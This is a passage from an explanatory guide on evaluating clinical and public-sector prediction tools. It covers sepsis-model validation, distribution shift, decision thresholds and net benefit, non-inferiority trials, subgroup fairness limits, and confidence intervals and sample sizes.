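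Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low cut-off and without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These were the sepsis patients in the study whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. The complaint about the cut-off is weak, because the researchers' choice was within Epic's recommended range, a higher cut-off would have missed even more patients, and AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. The argument for local tuning is stronger, and Epic made tuning possible in its next version.

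Other tests of the first version gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

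Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. Its AUROC was higher than version 1's at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

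| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, its tool would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Each hospital therefore has to set its own cut-off, even after tuning.

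The last column shows a version of the quality filter problem. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If those cases count as missed, sensitivity drops from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert, but the 60% figure still overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the tool catches.

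Measured performance also still depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 against three established definitions at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and reported AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 when they counted only predictions from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common response to suspected sepsis.

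A hospital that has not tested the model can use these studies to guess whether the model will perform better or worse there than average. Version 2 was weaker at the two systems that consisted only of large specialist centres, where sepsis was more common and often began later in the stay. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for version 1, which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The size of the difference is harder to predict. Epic's own tests of version 2 at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, a much narrower range than the four health systems found. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

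### Later periods and damaged inputs

Evaluators can also test a system on cases more recent than its training data to see whether ordinary changes in patients and practice have already reduced performance. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. They calculated the AUROC for each week and detected no decline. The test period did not include a full winter, so it provides little evidence about performance during flu season.

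A test on later data predicts future performance only if the next few years resemble the last few. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the start of the pandemic in 2020 sharply increased sepsis alerts. No test on patients from 2019 could have shown this increase.

Evaluators can sometimes imitate a change that has not happened yet by altering the inputs of labelled test cases in a controlled way and measuring performance again. The FDA draft mentions shifting or rotating an image, changing the brightness and adding random noise. It describes sensitivity to such changes as a particular risk for software that uses an ordinary phone camera. Evaluators can increase the alteration step by step until performance drops below the acceptance threshold, then write that limit into the conditions of use, for example as a minimum brightness.

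The equivalent for database records is to delete fields, delay updates or swap units. Simulated faults are usually simpler than real ones. Deleting results at random affects all patients equally, but when a laboratory's computer fails, the missing results may all belong to the sickest patients. The method also assumes that the fault doesn't change the true label, and it covers only faults that someone has thought of.

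Testers can imitate normal variation better by measuring the same patients repeatedly, first with the same operator and machine and then with different ones. The FDA draft recommends such studies where feasible. They show how much the output varies when the patient has not changed, but not whether the output is correct.

### Reweighting to another population

If evaluators know how a new site's population differs from the test population, they can estimate performance there without collecting new labels. They give each test case a weight equal to its type's share at the new site divided by that type's share in the test data.

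Suppose 80% of the people with a disease in the test data are under 65. The tool finds 90% of them and 75% of the older people, so its overall sensitivity is 87%. At a new site, half the people with the disease are older. To estimate sensitivity there, each younger case gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each older case a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The result is 82.5%, which is less certain than the original figure because it relies heavily on the few older cases. If the test data contained no older people, weighting could not make up for their absence.

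Reweighting also assumes that people with the same recorded traits have the same chance of the outcome at both sites. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when this is false, using a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the estimate with the true score.

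| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume nothing changed | Reweight | Match to old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting gave almost exact estimates when users' behaviour changed. After the database fault, its estimates were worse than assuming nothing had changed, because it treated active users with missing data as inactive people who were likely to leave. The last method matches new records with similar old ones and gives them the same labels, which works only if the way data are recorded has changed and the people have not. When both behaviour and recording changed, neither method beat the assumption of no change. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend finding out from the data pipeline what went wrong and reproducing both changes on labelled data, which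 generally gave better estimates in their experiments.

The simplest kind of reweighting changes only the prevalence. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and screens 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | about 16% |

To keep the positive predictive value at 50% when prevalence is 2%, the tool could flag only 180 of the 9,800 healthy people. It would need a specificity of about 98%, with no loss of sensitivity.

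This calculation is correct only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the Epic results show how misleading it can be when they don't. Sepsis was present in 1.8% of the analyzed visits at MetroHealth and 4.1% at Michigan. An evaluator who took MetroHealth's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 96% and adjusted for Michigan's prevalence would have expected a positive predictive value of about 39% at Michigan. The actual value was 13%, lower than MetroHealth's 20%, because specificity at Michigan was only 83%. Michigan's patients without sepsis were harder to tell apart from those who had it.

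### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Reweighting requires a particular new population. If evaluators don't know where the system will go, they can calculate how badly it would do in the least favourable part of the test population, as long as that part is not too small. They choose a minimum share *α*, such as 20%, and define

worst-case error = the highest average error in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share *α* of the test population

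They first choose the traits that may define a subpopulation, then estimate the error for each combination of traits. Next, they sort the combinations from worst to best and average the errors over the worst 20% of people. For the X-ray tool, the figures might be:

| People with a collapsed lung | Share | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machine, over 70 | 5% | 40% |
| Portable machine, 70 or under | 10% | 25% |
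| Fixed machine, over 70 | 25% | 12% |
| Fixed machine, 70 or under | 60% | 5% |

Overall, the tool misses 10.5% of cases, so its sensitivity is 89.5%. The worst fifth consists of everyone X-rayed on the portable machine and some of the older patients X-rayed on the fixed one. The tool misses (5 × 40% + 10 × 25% + 5 × 12%) ÷ 20 = 25.5% of them, so its sensitivity for this group is 74.5%.

The result also limits how high the miss rate can go if the mix of patients changes. The tool will miss at most 25.5% of cases as long as none of the four types becomes more than five times as common as in the test (1 ÷ 20%) and the miss rate within each type stays the same. A new portable machine or a new definition of a collapsed lung could raise the rates within types and push the overall miss rate above 25.5%.

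The choice of traits matters as much as the choice of *α*. The calculation can overlook a failing group if it uses too few traits, but if it uses too many, it just collects the cases that the tool got wrong. Evaluators should identify the worst combinations in one half of the data and measure the error in the other half, as they should for groups found by an automatic search.

A worst case can be so unlikely that it should not decide whether a hospital may use the tool. Perhaps no ward will ever see the exact mix of patients in the example, but the calculation shows that the portable machine accounts for most of the problem. The hospital could collect more images from that machine to check the estimate, ask the supplier to improve the tool's performance on those images, or remove the machine from the conditions of use.

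## How is the minimum acceptable performance chosen?

The 85% minimum in the screening example was an assumption. Evaluators can set an actual minimum by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm, by comparing the tool with current practice, or by adopting a goal based on earlier evidence. The same tool can pass under one method and fail under another.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

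Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to send someone with a risk *p* of disease for a follow-up examination. Let C_FN be the harm of missing a person who is ill (a false negative) and C_FP the harm of examining a person who is healthy (a false positive). The expected harm is *p* × C_FN without the examination and (1 − *p*) × C_FP with it. The two are equal when

*p* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The examination is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above that threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A doctor who acts at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary examinations for each case found.

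People disagree about how to weigh the harms of different errors. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery by estimating the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A 10% risk is a commonly recommended cut-off for advanced surgery, but clinicians from different countries gave figures from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations per cancer, compared with 1.5 at 40%. This disagreement is about values, so more test data would not settle it.

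Sometimes the risk threshold for treatment can be calculated from the treatment's known effects. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If the two events are equally harmful, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

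In public administration, a false alarm may be worse than a missed case. If a benefits agency considers wrongly stopping a payment four times as bad as missing an overpayment, it should stop a payment only when the probability of an overpayment exceeds 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. An agency that counted only its own losses would stop payments at a much lower probability, so the threshold depends on whose harm is counted.

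The formula gives an operating point, provided that the scores are well calibrated. To get from there to an acceptance threshold, evaluators have to add up the good and harm that the tool does at that cut-off. Decision curve analysis does this with a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues define as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

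Here *w* is the odds at the chosen risk, which equals C_FP ÷ C_FN. At a risk of 10%, *w* is 1/9. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding three cases per 100 people with no false alarms. Evaluators compare the tool's net benefit with that of flagging everyone, flagging no one and any other realistic option.

The table does this for the screening tool, with *w* set to 1/9 and an invented figure for current practice. It gives net benefit in cases found per 10,000 people.

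| | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everybody | 500 | 9,500 | −556 |
| Current practice | 400 | 500 | 344 |
| Screening tool | 438 | 950 | 332 |

The tool is much better than no screening but slightly worse than current practice. With 950 false alarms, it would have to find 450 of the 500 cases to match current practice, so the minimum sensitivity based on harms is 90% here. The tool's sensitivity of 87.6% is above the assumed minimum of 85% but below this one.

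Compared with current practice, the tool finds 38 more cases and wrongly flags 450 more people, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues advise recommending a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable weights for a miss relative to a false alarm. If that range runs from 9 to 19, neither option has the higher net benefit throughout, and the domain authority has to decide whose view of the harms to adopt.

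Net benefit also depends on prevalence. In the town where 1% of people have the disease, the tool's net benefit is 88 − 990 ÷ 9, or −22, so the town would be better off without it. With these weights, the tool does more harm than good wherever prevalence is below about 1.25%.

Van Calster and colleagues therefore object to fixed minimums for sensitivity. A requirement to find at least 90% of cancers can require very different risk cut-offs depending on specificity and prevalence, and they see no basis for it in decision analysis. The criticism is fair when someone picks the figure in isolation. But a regulator that approves a tool for hundreds of clinics can hardly set a separate minimum for each, and sensitivity is easier to check than net benefit. One compromise is to calculate net benefit at the lowest and highest prevalence in the tool's conditions of use, and set minimums for sensitivity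 and specificity that keep net benefit acceptable at both.

### Comparing with current practice

A second approach allows the tool to be worse than current practice by at most a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Some margin is necessary because no trial can measure performance exactly. A margin can also allow a small loss of accuracy in return for another benefit, such as less work for staff.

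The MASAI trial used this approach to test AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the trial would succeed if this rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. The entry's justification for the margin is the "interplay of number of interval cancers and workload".

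The results for workload and cancers found come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the other results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
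| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper end was below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The data are compatible with either a reduction in interval cancers or a modest increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

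At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether a 44% cut in readings justifies that risk is another value judgment, even with a comparator. Trial size also limits the choice of margin. Hernström and colleagues report that the trial needed 100,000 women for a 20% margin, and a 10% margin would have required nearly four times as many.

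The margin applied to all women together. Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity consistent across age and breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, at 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). Hall notes that the trial used one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and had no data on race or ethnicity. So it can't show whether the margin holds for each ethnic group or with other equipment.

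The size of a margin is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it applies to. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a margin of 5% for sensitivity and specificity. The AI met it for both, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. Those ten extra recalls per 1,000 women would noticeably increase a busy clinic's workload.

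A comparator can also set a low standard if current practice is poor. If each new tool's interval cancer rate can be up to 20% higher than the last tool's, three replacements in a row could raise the rate by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73), even though every tool passed its trial. Evaluators can prevent this compounding by always comparing new tools with the original practice.

### Adopting a fixed performance goal

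Sometimes current practice offers no useful comparison. Many people with diabetes never get the regular eye examinations that would detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR, an AI system that detects it in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office, therefore had to meet fixed performance goals. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

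*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the AI. Professional photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, which a specialist centre graded to supply the labels. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the AI found 173 of them.

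Two sets of figures in the paper could pass for the minimum:

| | Figure the test had to rule out | Figure reported as the goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The paper's summary compares the results with the higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical plan required the trial only to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The interval for specificity lies above both 77.5% and 82.5%. The interval for sensitivity lies above 75% but includes values below 85%, so the trial did not demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 85%. Anyone who borrows a goal from an earlier trial should check whether it is the minimum that trial had to demonstrate or a higher figure used for comparison.

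Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the higher figures to expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard, so a minimum sensitivity of 75% was at least above what those specialists achieved. It is harder to explain why the minimum was higher for specificity than for sensitivity, since they call sensitivity the safety criterion on the grounds that a false alarm leads only to a visit to an eye specialist.

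The measured sensitivity also depends on which people are counted. The AI returned no result for 33 people because of poor image quality, and ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity drops to 83.2%. In a separate worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the AI was wrong about all 40 people whose reference grading was incomplete, which gave a sensitivity of 80.7%. Both figures are between 75% and 85%.

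A performance goal needs a reference standard as well as a number. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes another test of IDx-DR, on Dutch patients, in which specialists graded the images under two sets of criteria. The system's sensitivity was 91% under one set and 68% under the other, so it would have met a 75% minimum only under the first.

### Writing a requirement for subgroups

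Neither trial set a separate minimum for each subgroup. Evaluators can set a floor that every group must reach, or a maximum gap or ratio between groups. The table applies invented limits to the screening tool and three others.

| Sensitivity in groups A and B | Floor: at least 85% in each | Gap: at most 5 points | Sensitivity ratio: at least 0.8 | Miss ratio: at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 70% (screening tool) | Fails | Fails (22) | Fails (0.76) | Fails (3.8) |
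| 60% and 58% | Fails | Passes (2) | Passes (0.97) | Passes (1.1) |
| 97% and 86% | Passes | Fails (11) | Passes (0.89) | Fails (4.7) |
| 99% and 96% | Passes | Passes (3) | Passes (0.97) | Fails (4.0) |

The second tool performs almost equally in both groups but misses about 40% of cases in each, and only the floor rules it out. The last tool performs well in both groups, but it is four times as likely to miss the disease in a person from group B who has it as in one from the other group. It passes on one ratio and fails on the other because one compares success rates and the other compares error rates, so a requirement has to specify which ratio to use.

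With more than two groups, evaluators also need to choose a reference rate for comparison. One method in a biometrics standard from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) compares the largest error rate with the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If two groups have miss rates of 8% and 30%, the geometric mean is about 15.5%, so the higher rate is about 1.9 times the mean.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, sets a fixed limit in its digital identity rules on how often a biometric system may accept the wrong person. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that a draft revision tightened the limit from one false match in 1,000 attempts to one in 10,000, because the technology had improved and other standards were already stricter. NIST (2025) published the final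 revision that July. A limit like this protects every group only if evaluators check it separately for each group.

The FDA has proposed limits on how much pulse oximeters' accuracy may vary with skin tone. These devices shine light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and skin pigment can affect the reading. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends that manufacturers test whether a device performs comparably across skin tones. Under the proposed criteria, the average error may differ between skin tones by less than 1.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The limit is looser for patients with less oxygen in their blood. The FDA intends to publish a list of devices whose labels state that they meet the standard.

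The pulse oximeter document is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, while FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices is in the top tier. In the AI draft, FDA recommends that manufacturers evaluate whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", which does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

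The best-known ratio is the four-fifths rule in US hiring. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, so the employer may have to justify its procedure. The rule doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool can satisfy it and still choose the wrong people in one group.

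The rule's future is uncertain because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027. The commission says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

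### When prevalence differs between groups

Some combinations of requirements are impossible to meet. Suppose a tool gives each person a risk score of either 60% or 10% and flags everyone who scores 60%. It is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people, C and D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% (of whom ill) | 400 (240) | 200 (120) |
| Scored 10% (of whom ill) | 600 (60) | 800 (80) |
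| Prevalence | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 240 of 300 = 80% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 160 of 700 = 23% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

A score means the same risk in both groups, but the error rates differ. Fewer people in group D have a high score, so a larger share of its ill people have a low one. To raise sensitivity in group D to 80%, the tool would have to flag half of those with a 10% score. It would then wrongly flag 440 of the group's 800 healthy people, or 55%.

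Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used a general relation between these quantities:

share of healthy people flagged = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same sensitivity but different prevalence, the share of healthy people flagged must differ between them, unless the tool makes no false alarms or finds no cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal, a score can't be calibrated in each group and also have the same average across groups among people with the outcome and the same average across groups among people without it.

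These results explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black people high-risk more often than white people. The company behind the tool replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the two groups.

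An authority therefore must decide which kind of equality matters for the decision. If a doctor reads the score as a risk, calibration matters most. If a flag leads to detention or a stopped payment, the share of innocent people flagged may matter more. If the harms are the same in each group, the harm formula gives a single risk cut-off for everyone, which usually produces unequal sensitivity when prevalence differs between groups.

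Performance floors can avoid the conflict because they don't require equal performance across groups. In both groups, the tool in the table would detect at least 55% of people with the condition and flag no more than 25% of healthy people, while staying perfectly calibrated. Whether those requirements are strict enough depends on the harm that errors would cause.

### Meeting a gap limit by getting worse

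A supplier can narrow the gap between groups by making the tool worse for the group it serves better. If the screening tool's sensitivity in group A fell from 92% to 75%, the gap with group B would shrink from 22 points to five and meet the limit. The tool would then miss 130 of the 500 cases instead of 62, and nobody in group B would be better off.

Adding a floor of 85% for each group prevents this, because the tool has to improve in group B. But if a tool scores 92% in one group and 86% in the other, the supplier could still meet the five-point limit on the gap by lowering the first figure to 91%. Requiring the tool to perform at least as well in every group as the previous version did would prevent this too, although it might block an update that helps one group a lot and harms another slightly.

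A performance floor can also leave a group worse off. If MASAI had required 75% sensitivity at every level of breast density, AI-supported screening would have failed for women with extremely dense breasts, for whom its sensitivity was 71.1%. Those women would have gone back to standard screening, which found 60% of their cancers. Where the current service is below the floor, it makes more sense to require that the tool be no worse than current practice in any group, and to treat the floor as a target with a deadline. That exception should not apply if the group could get a better service another way, for example if the clinic kept two radiologists for their mammograms and also used the AI.

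## How much data shows that a subgroup meets the threshold?

The figures used so far, 92% for group A and 70% for group B, are the screening tool's true sensitivity in each group. In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity from a sample, and another sample from the same group would probably give a different estimate. If the tool detects the disease in 17 of 20 people who have it, its measured sensitivity is 85%, but in another 20 such people it could easily have detected 15 or 19 cases.

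### Comparing the lower bound with the threshold

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If evaluators repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A reliable version for percentages is the Wilson interval. It contains every possible true sensitivity *s* for which

|measured sensitivity − *s*| ≤ 1.96 × √[*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*]

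where *n* is the number of people with the disease in the test.

A group passes the test only if the whole interval lies above the acceptance threshold, so evaluators compare the threshold with the interval's lower bound, not with the measured figure. The group fails if the whole interval lies below the threshold, and the result is inconclusive if the threshold falls inside the interval. The table applies these rules to the screening example, treating the earlier counts as real test results and adding a small group of patients scanned on an older machine.

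| | Found | Measured sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval | At least 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 368 of 400 | 92% | 89% to 94% | Met |
| Group B | 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% | Not met |
| Everyone | 438 of 500 | 87.6% | 84% to 90% | Not shown |
| Older machine | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% | Not shown |

On the older machine, the tool might miss anywhere from one in 20 cases to more than a third. Even the overall result of 87.6%, which comes from 500 people with the disease, does not show that the true sensitivity is at least 85%.

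With only 20 cases, the older machine could not have met the 85% threshold. Even if the tool had found all 20, the lower bound would have been 84%. A group needs at least 22 cases, all of them found, to pass. The tool would have clearly failed only if it had found 13 or fewer of the 20, so any result from 14 to 20 is inconclusive.

A common shortcut, the Wald interval, uses the measured sensitivity instead of *s* on the right-hand side of the formula. For 17 of 20 it runs from 69% to 101%, and for 20 of 20 it runs from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying certainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that 95% Wald intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, especially in small samples with high accuracy. Wilson intervals contained it at least 89% of the time and usually came within 2.5 percentage points of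 the intended 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson intervals for small samples, or a simple Bayesian alternative.

### What the FDA draft recommends

FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices applies the same rule. Manufacturers can compare the lower limit of a 95% two-sided interval with a clinically justified performance goal set in advance. The draft calls conclusions based on the measured figure alone "not generally acceptable" in the primary analysis. With a goal of 85%, a group whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing, because the interval misses the true value about 5% of the time and lies entirely above it in half of those cases.

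The draft also recommends fixing the statistical plan before the test, including the sample size, the subgroup analysis and the method for handling several tests at once. Developers should not see the test data while building the model or adjust the model afterwards. Westphal and Zapf (2024) explain one reason for such rules in *Statistical inference for diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple comparisons*. Researchers who choose the best model or cut-off on the same data they use to validate it tend to overestimate its accuracy, because its top result was partly due to chance.

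Another recommendation is to account for the correlation between observations from the same patient. Suppose 100 people with the disease supply four images each, and the tool finds the disease in 360 of the 400 images. If evaluators treat the images as independent, the interval runs from 87% to 93% and the tool passes. But a tool that misses the disease in one image of a patient will often miss it in the others. If the correlation between images of the same patient is 0.6, the 400 images provide about as much information as images from 400 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6), or 143, separate patients. The interval then runs from 84% to 94%, which does not show that the tool meets the threshold.

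Under the draft, a manufacturer needs this level of proof for a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A manufacturer that claims only that its device works in adults could therefore submit a result such as 17 of 20 for women over 75.

### How many people a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will show that the tool meets the threshold when it really does. It depends on how far the tool's true sensitivity is above the threshold. For 80% power and a 2.5% chance of passing a group that is exactly at the threshold, the number of people with the disease needs to be about

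*n* = {[1.96 × √(*s*₀ × (1 − *s*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*s*₁ × (1 − *s*₁))] ÷ (*s*₁ − *s*₀)}²

where *s*₀ is the threshold and *s*₁ is the sensitivity that evaluators expect. With a threshold of 85%:

| True sensitivity in the group | People with the disease needed | People to screen at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 92% | 176 | 3,520 |
| 90% | 363 | 7,260 |
| 88% | about 1,050 | about 21,000 |

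These numbers are for one subgroup. To pass with 363 cases, the tool has to find at least 322 of them, or 88.7%. If the subgroup makes up a fifth of the clinic's visitors and has the same prevalence as everyone else, the clinic would have to screen about 36,300 visitors to get 363 cases in that subgroup.

Evaluators can reduce the work by recruiting more people from the subgroup. They can also use archived cases, since sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, but archives, like vendors' test sets, may contain mostly obvious cases.

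### Searching many groups for a failure

Suppose evaluators test 20 independent groups that all perform exactly at the threshold, and flag a group if a result that low would occur by chance only 5% of the time. The probability that they flag none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so they have a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

Several corrections for this problem start from each group's p-value, which here is the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one if the group's true sensitivity were 85%. Suppose the five lowest p-values among the 20 groups are 0.1%, 0.26%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%.

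| Method | Rule | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Flag every p-value up to 5% | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Flag every p-value up to 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25% | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the lowest p-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, and stop at the first that is too high | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the last p-value in the ranking that is no higher than its rank × 0.25%, and flag it and all lower ones | 4 |

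Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false failure to 5%. Holm is never less sensitive, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false failures but limits their expected share of the flagged groups to 5%, at least when the groups are independent. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg to check many groups for performance gaps larger than a set tolerance. The method suits a first search, after which evaluators collect new data on the flagged groups. Holm is safer if a flag would immediately bar the tool from use in a group.

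Every correction makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose the tool's true sensitivity in a group is 70% and the test includes 20 cases. An exact test at the 5% level would detect the failure 39% of the time without a correction and 11% with a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups.

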